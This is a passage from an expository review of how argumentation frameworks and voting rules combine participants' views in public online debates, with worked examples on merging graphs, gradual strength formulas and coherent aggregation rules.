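Most debates on a public platform have far more participants than arguments, so a high quota can prevent cycles without giving any participant a veto. With *k* arguments, a cycle contains at most *k* attacks. If each attack needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the participants, fewer than 1/*k* of them can have left out any given attack in the cycle. At least one person must therefore have reported the entire cycle, so no cycle can arise if every participant's graph is free of them. For three arguments, the quota must exceed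 two thirds, the same threshold that List gives for the court. For ten arguments, it must exceed 90%, and few seriously disputed attacks will reach that level.

The theorem about admissible sets shows that, among fair and simple rules, only a quota of one preserves agreement that a set of arguments can defend itself. This is the union that Coste-Marquis and colleagues said could not be taken seriously. Chen and Endriss are more sympathetic to it because it takes every reported conflict into account. That may suit a small panel whose members all report attacks in good faith, but on an open platform one mistaken participant could add an attack on any argument.

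### Agreement for different reasons

Some of these failures may not be faults. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, 2015) gives an example in which three participants agree that *b* attacks *a*, but each thinks a different argument (*c*, *d* or *e*) defeats *b*. All three therefore accept *a* and reject *b*. Majority voting keeps only the attack from *b* to *a*, so the group accepts *b* and rejects *a*, contrary to every participant's view.

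Delobelle and colleagues think the group is right. Two of the three participants deny each attack on *b*, so each attack looks like one person's mistake. They extend the example to 100 participants, each with a private reason for rejecting *b* that the other 99 deny. Coste-Marquis and colleagues similarly point out that everybody may accept an argument for bad reasons, such as not knowing about the attacks on it.

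This defence is convincing only if the other 99 people have considered each attack and rejected it. If they have not thought about it, a hundred people have found a hundred separate faults in *b*, and the group should probably reject *b*.

The example comes from a wider test, in which Delobelle and colleagues checked six types of merging method against the desirable properties that Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge proposed in 2012 and more from other work. Distance-based merging with the sum did best, satisfying nine of the 23 properties. It respects unanimous and majority views about attacks, includes only attacks that some participant submitted, and returns the original graph if everybody submits the same one. Leximax satisfies the same properties except respect for majorities. A method that requires both a majority and the approval of certain participants fails even anonymity.

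None of the six methods preserves unanimous or majority agreement about extensions or accepted arguments. Delobelle and colleagues designed three of them, which label each attack with the number of people who report it. Two of these can delete the attacks with the least support until the group can accept something. This guarantees a non-empty result, but it doesn't help the three residents choose, because each of the three attacks has two supporters and deleting any one of them gives a different resident's graph.

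Delobelle and colleagues blame both the methods and the properties. They suggest one set of requirements for groups that care most about attacks and another for groups that care most about which arguments they accept. A city would need to decide which set applies before choosing a method. If residents want to know whether a proposal survives the objections that most people consider valid, attacks should come first. Accepted arguments should come first if everybody already supports the proposal, since it would be odd to reject it because people gave different reasons.

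The properties can also be difficult to check. Chen and Endriss report that Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge concentrated on the computational complexity of deciding whether a given rule has a given property. Running a rule can be hard too. Distance-based rules are intractable in general, although the difficulty depends on what the group requires of them. With shared arguments and no restrictions, the sum requires only a count for each attack. If the result must have no cycles, the attacks can't be counted separately because the decisions on them affect one another. Ten arguments allow 90 attacks and about 10²⁷ graphs, too many for a computer to try them all.

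### Merging values instead of attacks

People may disagree about attacks because they care about different things. In a value-based framework, each argument appeals to a value, and every participant ranks the values. An attack fails for a participant if she ranks the target's value above the attacker's. A group can merge these rankings and use the merged ranking to decide which attacks succeed. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares this with merging the participants' argument graphs directly.

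One example is a debate about banning diesel cars. The argument for the ban appeals to environmental responsibility. One objection, based on social fairness, is that artisans cannot afford new vehicles. The city could subsidise electric cars for them, but another argument, based on economic viability, is that the city cannot afford any extra costs. Three experts each rank four values. Under the Borda rule, a value gets one point for every value an expert ranks below it.

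| Value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the collective ranking, the argument about costs defeats the subsidy, and the objection about artisans defeats the ban. Majority voting on the experts' attacks gives the same graph.

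Now suppose Expert 2 swaps her two lowest values, fairness and infrastructure. Her graph stays the same, because arguments about fairness and arguments about infrastructure don't attack each other. But fairness now ties with the environment at four points. If the tie-breaking rule favours the environment, the objection about artisans no longer defeats the ban, and the group accepts the ban even though no expert has changed her mind about which arguments attack which.

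Lisowski and colleagues show that this problem is general when there are three or more values. If a rule for merging rankings respects unanimous preferences and always gives the same collective graph for the same individual graphs, it must be a dictatorship. The problem disappears if there are at most two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between them, because the graphs then reveal all the relevant preferences.

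A different drawback of merging the graphs directly is that the collective graph may not follow from any ranking of values, even when each participant's graph does. If the three residents' arguments appeal to three different values, Resident 1's graph follows from ranking those values in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. The orders for Residents 2 and 3 are *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *a*, *b*. No ranking can produce the majority's cycle, because each value would have to rank above the next all the way around. Lisowski and colleagues used Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about combining preferences, to prove that no rule satisfying unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship can guarantee a collective graph that comes from a ranking, even if every participant's graph does.

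They suggest combining the two approaches by inferring a ranking from each participant's graph, merging the rankings and drawing the collective graph from the result. This always gives a graph that fits some ranking. But a participant's graph may fit several rankings, so somebody has to decide in advance which one to infer, and the diesel debate shows that this choice can determine the verdict. The combined method doesn't settle the residents' dispute either, because the Borda rule gives each of their three values three points.

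All of these methods assume that participants agree on which value each argument appeals to, but that agreement may be hard to reach. For example, a resident could regard the objection about artisans as a point about the economy, in which case Expert 2 would rank it above the ban.

### Merging support

Researchers have studied support links less than attacks. *Collective Argumentation: The Case of Aggregating Support-Relations of Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2021) considers participants who agree about the arguments and attacks but disagree about which arguments support which. Some properties survive merging, but it is difficult to preserve agreement that a set of arguments is a preferred extension, as defined for graphs with support. *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)* (2021) merges both attacks and supports in a more detailed model. It finds that most properties can be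 preserved if all participants agree on them before merging, though sometimes only under significant restrictions.

The meaning of support matters for these results. The study of support links covers deductive support, where accepting one argument commits a person to accepting another, and necessary support, where the second argument cannot stand without the first. It leaves evidential support for future work. Many comments in a public debate offer neither deductive nor necessary support. A resident who says that free entrance would help poor families gives one reason among several, and the proposal could stand without it.

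### Could each participant supply a graph?

Merging is a lot of work for participants. There are 42 possible attacks among seven arguments, as in the diesel debate, and 380 among 20. A jury or a panel of experts might work through 42. Ranking four values would be much less work, if the group can agree on the values.

On a public platform, most people read a few comments and perhaps reply to one. Their graphs would be almost empty, so the result would depend on how the method treats the gaps. Coste-Marquis and colleagues assume that if a participant knows two arguments and reports no attack between them, the omission is deliberate. Suppose 1,000 residents have read the same arguments and each has posted one reply attacking one of them. If every gap counts as a denial, 999 people reject each attack that only one resident has reported. Majority voting then discards all such attacks and accepts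 their targets. But if a gap means that the resident hasn't considered that pair of arguments, the expansion step gives everyone the one available opinion, and every attack enters the collective graph even if only one person reported it.

The data are identical in both cases. Coste-Marquis and colleagues suggest extending their method to participants who are unsure about some attacks, so that a resident could say "I don't know" instead of denying an attack by default, but the platform would still have to ask her. It is more realistic for the platform to build one shared graph and ask residents to vote on individual links.

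## How can votes be turned into strengths for arguments?

Once a platform has one shared graph and some votes, it can give every argument a strength from 0 to 1. The usual method starts with the share of voters who approve of an argument and lowers that number if the argument has strong attackers. Researchers call such methods gradual semantics because they replace the labels "in", "out" and "undecided" with degrees. Participants don't have to submit a labelling or a graph, so a resident can take part by voting on just two comments.

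Leite and Martins (2011), in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, proposed a model of this kind for social networks. For an argument *a* with attackers *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the general equation is:

*M*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) ⋏ ¬(*M*(*b*₁) ⋎ … ⋎ *M*(*b*ₙ))

Here *M* is an argument's final strength and *τ* is its starting strength, which depends only on the votes for and against it. The operation ⋎ combines the attackers' strengths into one number, ¬ converts that number into the share of *a* that survives, and ⋏ applies this share to the starting strength. The designer of a platform can choose each operation. In the product version, the starting strength is:

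*τ*(*a*) = positive votes / (positive votes + negative votes + *ε*)

where *ε* is a small positive number. Combining *x* and *y* gives *x* + *y* − *xy*, the surviving share is one minus the result, and the last operation is multiplication. The whole equation then simplifies to:

*M*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) × (1 − *M*(*b*₁)) × … × (1 − *M*(*b*ₙ))

Suppose 80% of voters approve of an argument and 50% approve of its only attacker. Ignoring *ε*, the argument's strength is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. If somebody then posts an objection to the attacker and 60% approve of it, the attacker falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20 and the original argument recovers to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The original argument can never rise above 0.8, however many defenders it has. This limit is deliberate. In *Social Argumentation Systems*, a survey that Leite co-wrote, Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues (2025) argue that the direct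 votes on an argument should set an upper limit on its strength.

### Arguments that attack each other

If the two arguments attack each other, each strength depends on the other. If *x* is the strength of the 80% argument and *y* is the strength of the 50% argument, then *x* = 0.8(1 − *y*) and *y* = 0.5(1 − *x*). Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 0.4 + 0.4*x*, so *x* is about 0.67 and *y* about 0.17. The more popular argument's strength rises from 0.40 to 0.67 because it now weakens its attacker.

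A large debate can have thousands of such equations, and no method solves them exactly in a fixed number of steps. Bikakis and colleagues start with a guess and recalculate the arguments one at a time, always using the latest values, until the numbers stop changing. If the two arguments start at 0.8 and 0.5, the first one's strength changes to 0.40, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.65 as it approaches 0.67. The method takes well under a second for 5,000 arguments when 10% of all pairs have attacks between them.

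Eğilmez, Martins and Leite (2013) proved in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks* that at least one solution always exists if the operations are continuous and meet a few other sensible conditions. They also want at most one solution, since people who have put effort into a debate will not be satisfied to learn that every argument wins in some solution. This is the reason for *ε*. Without it, two arguments that attack each other and have only positive votes could have any two strengths that add up to 1, whereas with it both have a strength of about 0.5.

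Leite and Martins conjectured that the product version always has exactly one solution. In *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (2017), Amgoud, Bonzon, Leite and colleagues proved this for up to three arguments and found a counterexample with four. In the counterexample, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the corners of a square, neighbouring arguments attack each other, and each argument has one positive vote. With *ε* set to 0.1, there are three solutions.

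| Solution | *a* and *c* | *b* and *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The step-by-step method stops at one of these without indicating that there are others. Even in a perfectly symmetrical debate, the winner depends on the order in which the program updates the arguments. If every argument starts at 0.5 and the program updates them in alphabetical order, *b* and *d* win. If it starts with *b* and finishes with *a*, then *a* and *c* win.

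There is only one solution if, for every argument, the number of attackers times the starting strength is less than 1. This condition is demanding, since an argument with 80% approval can have only one attacker. Debates without cycles also have only one solution, because a program can start with the arguments that have no attackers and then work through the arguments they attack. Bikakis and colleagues still list a unique solution as a guarantee of the product version, but it holds only under conditions like these.

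Amgoud and colleagues consider a repair that divides every starting strength by the number of arguments, solves the equations and multiplies the results by that number. This guarantees a single solution, but it makes the ranking depend on irrelevant arguments. In their example with six arguments, one argument scores 0.7074 and another 0.7058. Adding 1,000 arguments unconnected to either reverses their order, with the first now scoring 0.9074 and the second 0.97.

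### Votes on attacks

People may vote for a comment that has nothing to do with the argument it supposedly attacks. In an example from Eğilmez and colleagues, the claim that governments should ban smoking has 70 votes for and 70 against. One participant attacks it with the comment "I like turtles", which gets 19 positive votes and one negative, and the claim's strength drops to 0.02.

Their solution is to let people vote on each attack as well. The platform multiplies the attacker's strength by the approval of the attack before using it in the product formula:

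*M*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) × (1 − *τ*(*b*₁→*a*) × *M*(*b*₁)) × … × (1 − *τ*(*b*ₙ→*a*) × *M*(*b*ₙ))

Only four of 40 voters accept that liking turtles counts against a smoking ban. Including these votes raises the strength of the claim for the ban to 0.35, close to the 0.39 it would have without the turtle argument.

Votes on attacks can also break a tie. If two arguments with 50% approval attack each other, both have a strength of 0.33. But if 90% of voters accept the first argument's attack and 70% accept the second's, the first argument rises to 0.39 while the second stays at 0.33. However, a debate can have more attacks than arguments, and each attack needs enough votes to be informative.

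### Adding support

Like Dung's model, the product formula has no support links. Some later models add them, but this is easy to do badly. Quaestio-it, a question-and-answer platform that Bikakis and colleagues describe, used one formula for arguments with only attackers and another for those with only supporters. If an argument had both, the platform averaged the two results. An argument with a starting strength of 0.5 and attackers with a combined strength of 0.8 gets a strength of 0.10. Adding a supporter with a strength of only 0.01 triples this to 0.30, because the platform then averages the two results.

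DF-QuAD avoids such jumps. QuAD stands for "quantitative argumentation debate", a model in which pro and con arguments form trees below the possible answers to a question, and DF stands for "discontinuity-free". Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it for difficult decisions that involve incomplete knowledge and people with conflicting views. Each argument has a starting strength *τ*, called its base score, and the calculation has two steps:

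1. Combine the attackers into a single number *A*, which is one minus the product of (1 − strength) over all attackers. Combine the supporters into *S* in the same way.
2. If *A* is at least as large as *S*, the strength is *τ* − *τ*(*A* − *S*). Otherwise it is *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*S* − *A*).

An argument keeps its base score if *A* and *S* are equal. If it has no supporters, the result is the same as in the product formula.

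Rago and Toni added votes to this model in *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* (2017). They calculate the base score as follows:

*τ*(*a*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (positive votes − negative votes) / number of users

The division is by all users, including those who did not vote on the argument, so an argument without votes starts at 0.5. Their main example is the debate about whether the UK should leave the European Union. Suppose ten people take part and vote like this:

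| Statement | Role | For | Against | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UK should leave the EU | target | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Staying is good for the economy | attack | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| EU immigration policies are bad for the UK | support | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Membership fees are too high | support | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The only attacker has a strength of 0.9, so *A* = 0.9. The supporters combine to *S* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The target's strength is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If somebody adds the argument that staying is good for world peace, this new attack starts at 0.5 even with no votes. It raises *A* to 0.95 and lowers the target's strength to 0.425.

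Rago and Toni also use the graph to find gaps in the debate. Suppose a voter opposes leaving and rejects the economic argument, but agrees that the EU's immigration policies are bad for the UK. They class her as irrational, because she accepts a reason for leaving and no reason against it. Their poll then lets her add the missing reason, such as world peace. Asking her for one is useful, but "irrational" seems too harsh, because she may think that immigration is not important enough to decide the matter.

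### The choice of formula

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) applies gradual semantics to a very small group. An assistive robot has two users, a caregiver and a care recipient, who want different things during a frailty assessment. Each possible preference is an argument, and the users' reasons and the robot's observations support or attack it. The robot recalculates the strengths as the situation changes and acts on the preference it selects. Vote shares would give little information with only two users, so the base scores can instead reflect how much an argument matters to a user.

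Civit and colleagues use the quadratic energy model, which adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get a total *E*. If *E* is positive, the argument's strength is *τ* + (1 − *τ*) × *E*²/(1 + *E*²). Otherwise it is *τ* − *τ* × *E*²/(1 + *E*²). They chose this model because it satisfies a long list of desirable properties and usually needs fewer steps than other formulas when the graph has cycles.

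In the Brexit example with ten voters, *E* = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the quadratic energy model gives the case for leaving a strength of 0.52. DF-QuAD gave 0.45. With the same votes and graph, the arguments therefore strengthen the proposal under the quadratic energy model but weaken it under DF-QuAD. For the 80% argument with a 50% attacker, the product formula gives 0.40 and the quadratic energy model gives 0.64. A third formula, which Eğilmez and colleagues discuss, subtracts the strength of the strongest attacker and gives 0.30.

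Bikakis and colleagues recommend deciding which principles matter for an application, then choosing a formula that satisfies them. Two prominent principles are balance and monotonicity. Balance requires any difference between an argument's strength and its base score to reflect an imbalance between its attackers and supporters. Monotonicity means, for example, that strengthening an attacker never helps its target. These principles rule out some bad formulas, but Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) report in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* that the components of both DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model satisfy them. The principles do not determine whether one strong objection outweighs two moderate reasons, the point on which the two formulas differ in the Brexit example. Experiments would be needed to find out which answer people would give.

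When a graph has cycles, the strengths a formula computes may also never settle. Rapberger and colleagues tested this on artificial debates made of assumptions and inference rules. When they translated the debates into ordinary argument graphs and applied established formulas, the strengths settled in only about 70% of scenarios. With new formulas that score the assumptions directly, the strengths settled in 90%. QuAD avoids the problem by not allowing cycles, which is reasonable for threaded comments because a reply can only respond to something older.

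### One vote against a thousand

Eğilmez and colleagues warn that users will lose interest if a single new vote can change the whole outcome of a debate, but the product formula allows this. Suppose 1,000 people like an argument and nobody dislikes it. Somebody then posts an attack, which gets one like. With *ε* at 0.1, the attack has a strength of 1/1.1 = 0.91, and the popular argument's strength falls from almost 1 to 0.09. A smaller *ε* makes the drop larger. Although the formula responds smoothly to changes in strength, the first like on a new argument raises that argument's strength from 0 to 0.91 in one step.

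People have also had the least time to answer new attacks. *Who has the last word?*, by Boschi, Young and colleagues, applied accept-or-reject rules based on Dung's model to debates on Kialo and found that comments without replies have an enormous influence on which other arguments count as justified.

Votes are meant to help distinguish good objections from bad ones, and one like is very little evidence that an objection is good. This is a problem even if good objections should be able to defeat popular arguments. In Dung's model, an argument with no attackers defeats its target without any votes. If people pay attention, more votes can correct the problem, since nine dislikes for the new attack would bring its target back up to 0.90. But on a busy site it may take a while for nine people to read the attack, and some attacks will never get that many readers.

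A platform can instead correct the starting strengths for the number of votes. One common correction uses the Wilson score interval, an estimated range for the true approval rate that is wide when there are few votes. Quaestio-it used the lower end of the range as the starting strength, and s-mDiCE, a model by three of the survey's authors, can use the midpoint. The table shows what happens to the argument with 1,000 likes when the product formula uses each type of starting strength. The Wilson figures use a 95% confidence level, and the last row assumes the platform has 1,000 users.

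| Starting strength | New attack with one like | Popular argument afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive votes (*ε* = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Midpoint of the Wilson interval | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lower end of the Wilson interval | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rago and Toni's base score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower end of the interval protects the popular argument best. An argument with no votes starts at 0.5 under both the midpoint and Rago and Toni's base score, so an attack that nobody has read can halve the strength of its target. On large platforms, dividing by all users also keeps almost every comment close to 0.5, so the votes would hardly matter compared with the shape of the graph. With Barcelona's 40,000 participants, for example, a comment with 100 likes and no dislikes would start at 0.501.

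Using the lower end also holds back good objections that arrive late. An objection liked by all of its first ten voters has a strength of only 0.72. The lower end also gives limited protection against many attacks with few votes. Ten new attacks with one like each would reduce the popular argument to 0.10, even if some of them were duplicates.

Bikakis and colleagues also mention the option of ignoring arguments whose strength is below a threshold. This makes it easy to neutralise trolls, but a single vote can then lift an argument over the threshold and give it its full effect. They argue that the right sensitivity depends on the site. A small forum may want each vote to have a visible effect to keep the discussion lively, whereas a site that rates products should change its results slowly. A city that plans to act on the result is more like the product site.

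### What does a strength of 0.4 mean?

Under the product formula, a strength of 0.4 could describe an argument with 40% approval and no attackers, one with 80% approval and an attacker of strength 0.5, or one with 100% approval and an attacker of strength 0.6. The strength therefore can't be read as a share of people or as a probability. A city would probably want to treat these cases differently, since the first argument is unpopular, while the third is popular but has a serious objection to answer.

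Rago and Toni suggest reading a strength of 1 as accepted, 0.5 as neutral and 0 as rejected. But an argument reaches 1 only if every user votes for it and its supporters are at least as strong as its attackers, or if its supporters have a combined strength of 1 and its attackers have no strength. Almost no argument in a large debate will meet either condition, so a city would still have to decide how to treat the values in between.

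A cut-off at 0.5 is even harder to justify for the product formula, where attacks can only lower a strength. In the smoking debate, the claim that governments should ban smoking has a strength of 0.35, and the opposing claim, that governments should not interfere with the right to smoke, has 0.14. A cut-off at 0.5 would reject both, while comparing them favours a ban. Comparison is also closer to what the model's defenders intend. They imagine a display in which stronger arguments appear larger, and they prefer degrees to two or three labels because labels would hide the views of many voters. The robot also only needs to compare its users' preferences. A proposal with no explicit rival is harder to judge by comparison.

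Some of the ambiguity comes from the votes themselves, as with the dislikes for the Park Güell argument. In Apopsis, a debating platform that uses s-mDiCE, people who vote against an opinion can mark it as incorrect, irrelevant or lacking in evidence. The platform calculates separate scores for how widely people accept the opinion and how well its author has justified it. Letting people give reasons makes dislikes easier to interpret, but voting takes longer.

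Eğilmez and colleagues accept that labels such as "in" and "out" may make more sense when a group has to make a clear decision. Votes can still be used in that case. *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that deletes an attack if the attacker has a lower share of positive votes than its target. The group then uses the remaining attacks to work out which arguments it can accept.

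This can produce a contradictory verdict. In one of their examples, *a* attacks *b*, while *a* and *c* attack each other. Two of the six voters approve only of *a*, three only of *b* and one only of *c*. The method deletes the attack on *b* because *b* is more popular than *a*, so the group accepts both *a* and *b* although they conflict. Rossie and colleagues prefer to keep all the attacks and choose the preferred extension that best matches the votes. Accepting *a* alone agrees with ten of the 18 votes, while accepting *b* and *c* agrees with eight. The group therefore accepts *a* and rejects *b*, even though *b* has the most approvals.

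## Can contradictory opinions still give a coherent verdict on a proposal?

A group's verdict can be coherent even when its members contradict themselves, if the aggregation rule compares the votes on each argument with the verdicts on the arguments linked to it. Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues (2018) built a model of public debate on this idea in *Combining Social Choice Theory and Argumentation*. They consider it unrealistic to require a complete labelling from every participant, because people often contradict themselves and vote only on the arguments that interest them. A resident who accepts both a proposal and an objection to it, for example, breaks the rules for complete labellings, so a platform that enforced them would have to discard her votes or ask her to change them. Their model instead accepts any combination of votes and requires the collective result to be coherent.

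### The framework

The target-oriented discussion framework consists of a target, other arguments, and attacks and supports between them. A debate has four steps:

1. Somebody puts forward the target.
2. Participants add arguments one at a time. Each new argument must attack or support the target or an earlier argument. It can attack one and support another, but it can't do both to the same one.
3. When nobody has anything to add, participants label the target and the arguments "in" or "out". Anything a participant leaves unlabelled counts as undecided.
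4. An aggregation rule combines the labels.

Links run from newer arguments to older ones, so the graph has no cycles, and every chain of links leads to the target. The graph is still more flexible than threaded comments, where a reply answers only one comment. The label "undecided" covers both participants who weighed an argument without reaching a view and those who never saw it.

### Coherent labellings

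Coherence compares the direct opinion on an argument, which is its own label, with the indirect opinion, which comes from the labels of the arguments that attack or support it. For an argument *a*:

*Pro*(*a*) = accepted supporters + rejected attackers

*Con*(*a*) = accepted attackers + rejected supporters

A labelling is coherent if *Pro*(*a*) ≥ *Con*(*a*) for every accepted argument *a* and *Pro*(*a*) ≤ *Con*(*a*) for every rejected one. Arguments that nobody has attacked or supported are exempt. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues describe an accepted argument as having more in its favour than against it, but their formal definition allows ties.

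They also define a stricter version, *c*-coherence. An argument can be accepted only if *Pro* exceeds *Con* by more than *c*, rejected only if *Con* exceeds *Pro* by more than *c*, and undecided only if the two differ by at most *c*. They equate 0-coherence with ordinary coherence, but 0-coherence is more demanding because it forbids accepting or rejecting an argument when *Pro* and *Con* are tied, and forbids leaving it undecided when they are not. Ordinary coherence does not limit indecision, so a labelling that leaves every argument undecided is always coherent.

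Coherence can be too lenient because an accepted attacker counts as only one point among several, even when it should be decisive. Suppose the court case contained only the claim for damages and the two objections to it. Judge 1 accepts one objection and rejects the other, so *Pro* and *Con* are both 1. She can then coherently accept or reject the claim, although the law requires her to reject it.

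### Four rules, one debate

Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues compare four aggregation rules:

- The majority rule accepts an argument if more participants accept it than reject it, and rejects it in the opposite case. A tie leaves it undecided.
- The opinion-first rule does the same, but breaks ties by comparing *Pro* and *Con*.
- The support-first rule compares *Pro* and *Con* first and uses the votes only to break ties.
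- The balanced rule gives an argument +1, 0 or −1 for the votes and another +1, 0 or −1 for the comparison of *Pro* and *Con*. It accepts the argument if the sum is positive, rejects it if the sum is negative and is otherwise undecided.

In the last three rules, *Pro* and *Con* count the group's labels, not any one participant's, so a program labels the target last.

In one example, three neighbours debate whether to take fixed turns clearing leaves from the street at 6 a.m. One argument supports the proposal because it shares the work fairly. Another attacks it because 6 a.m. is too early, and a third because the schedule is too rigid. The complaint about the hour also supports the complaint about rigidity, since late risers would want to change the schedule.

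| | Fair | Too early | Too rigid | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | in | in | in | out |
| Bart | in | out | out | in |
| Cathy | in | in | out | in |
| Majority | in | in | out | in |
| Opinion first | in | in | out | in |
| Support first | in | in | in | out |
| Balanced | in | in | undecided | in |

Alan's and Bart's labellings are coherent, but Cathy's is not. She rejects the complaint about rigidity even though the only argument linked to it supports it and she accepts that argument. Her view still makes sense. She likes routines and gets up at seven, so a fixed schedule would suit her if it started later. She looks incoherent only because nobody has posted an argument in favour of fixed times.

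All four rules accept that the work is fairly shared and that 6 a.m. is too early, but they differ on the complaint about rigidity. The majority and opinion-first rules reject it by two votes to one. The support-first rule accepts it because an accepted argument supports it. The proposal then has two accepted attackers and only one accepted supporter, so it fails. Under the balanced rule, the votes and the supporting argument cancel out, so the complaint is undecided. The proposal's one accepted supporter and one accepted attacker also cancel out, so it passes on its two-to-one vote in favour.

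Opinion first differs from the majority rule only when votes tie. If Cathy had not voted on the proposal itself, the majority and balanced rules would leave it undecided, opinion first would accept it, and support first would still reject it.

### What the rules guarantee

Ganzer Ripoll (2021) develops the framework further in the doctoral thesis *Collective reasoning on multi-agent debates* and describes the properties of the four rules as follows.

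| Property | Majority | Opinion first | Balanced | Support first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective coherence | no | no | yes | yes |
| Works for all labellings, coherent or not | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anonymity, non-dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct unanimity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Endorsed unanimity | if participants are 0-coherent | if participants are coherent | if participants are 0-coherent | no |
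| Binary familiar monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Binary monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Familiar monotonicity, monotonicity | no | no | no | no |
| Supportiveness | no | no | no | no |
| Independence | yes | no | no | no |

Direct unanimity means that if everyone gives an argument the same label, the group does too. Endorsed unanimity means that the group must accept an argument if every participant accepts all its supporters and rejects all its attackers, and must reject it in the opposite case. The binary forms of monotonicity apply only to the labels "in" and "out". Under the "familiar" forms, an argument keeps its collective label when more people adopt that label, provided those people don't change their labels on any argument below it in the graph.

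Only the balanced and support-first rules guarantee a coherent result. Under the balanced rule, the votes can add at most 1 to an argument's score, so the total can be positive only if the comparison of *Pro* and *Con* contributes at least 0, which means that *Pro* is at least as large as *Con*. The support-first rule also accepts an argument only if *Pro* is at least as large as *Con*. The same reasoning applies to rejection. This proof does not assume that the participants are coherent.

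One participant with contradictory opinions is enough to show that the majority and opinion-first rules lack this guarantee. Suppose she accepts an argument and its only attacker. Both rules then accept both arguments, even though the attacked one has *Pro* at 0 and *Con* at 1. The balanced rule leaves the attacked argument undecided, and the support-first rule rejects it.

The neighbours' debate shows that the guarantee is modest. The balanced result is coherent only because the definition allows ties, and it is not 0-coherent. *Pro* and *Con* are equal for the accepted proposal, and the group is undecided about rigidity even though the only linked argument favours that complaint.

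### What coherence costs

The most serious drawback is the loss of direct unanimity. In an example from Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues, three participants all accept a proposal with five supporting arguments. Each participant accepts the first two arguments and a different one of the other three. That makes three out of five for everyone, and all three labellings are coherent. But the group rejects each of the last three arguments by two votes to one, which makes *Pro* 2 and *Con* 3. The balanced rule therefore gives an undecided verdict on a proposal that everyone accepts, and support first would reject it.

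This resembles the case of the three workers who opposed giving up a pay rise for different reasons, except that here nobody has named a drawback of the proposal. Rejecting an argument for a proposal counts against it as much as accepting an objection does, even though people who reject one reason for a park may have several others.

The failures of monotonicity are less worrying. All four rules fail the full version because of how they treat "undecided". If one person accepts an argument and another rejects it, the group is undecided, but if the second person then switches to undecided, matching the group, the group accepts the argument. Support first and the balanced rule also fail binary monotonicity, but only because a participant can change her mind about an argument and its attacker at once. The change in the attacker's label can then outweigh her vote on the argument itself.

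Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues recommend the balanced rule as the best compromise because they consider coherence the most important property and are willing to give up unanimity for it. But the rule often achieves coherence by leaving the proposal undecided. In the reduced court graph, two of the three judges vote against damages, but the court as a whole rejects both objections to paying them. The court refuses damages under the majority and opinion-first rules, awards them under the support-first rule, and reaches no decision under the balanced rule.

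The balanced rule also ignores the size of a majority. A vote of 1,000 to 0 for a proposal contributes +1, the same as a vote of 2 to 1. If the proposal has two accepted objections and one accepted supporting argument, together they contribute −1 and cancel the unanimous vote, even if each objection won by a single vote.

### Accepting an argument and its attacker

Under the balanced rule, the neighbours agree to clear leaves at 6 a.m. and also agree that 6 a.m. is too early. No complete labelling could accept both. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is weaker than conflict-freeness, the usual minimum requirement in argumentation theory, under which accepted arguments never attack one another. They leave the search for rules that satisfy conflict-freeness to future work. Raising *c* would not guarantee it, because enough accepted supporters can outweigh any accepted attacker.

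Whether this is a fault depends on what an attack means. Cathy can admit that an early start is a drawback and still think the proposal worthwhile. Many objections to public proposals are like this. A new bus lane may slow down cars and still be a good idea. A complete labelling would reject a proposal over any accepted drawback, so coherence is probably the better standard for such debates.

It is a poor standard for arguments that cannot both be true, such as the alibi and the crime-scene evidence in the murder case. The framework cannot fully represent that conflict because it bans cycles, so only the newer argument can attack the older one. Suppose a majority accepts both arguments and neither has any other links. The newer argument stays accepted, while the older one becomes undecided under the balanced rule and rejected under support first. So the order in which people posted the arguments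 determines which one stays accepted.

Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues defend giving up unanimity with a similar example. Everyone accepts two contradictory arguments, one for cutting taxes to improve the economy and one for balancing the budget to improve it, and the researchers would prefer a rule that rejects one of them. Their own rules don't reliably do this. If somebody adds one popular argument supporting the attacked position, *Pro* and *Con* are tied, and both the balanced and support-first rules accept the contradictory pair.

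A platform could ask people to mark contradictions separately from drawbacks, and forbid the group from accepting both sides of a contradiction. The existing labels can't make this distinction. As Ganzer Ripoll points out, "out" can mean that a participant thinks an argument is false, or that she thinks it is true but dislikes its content.

### Speed

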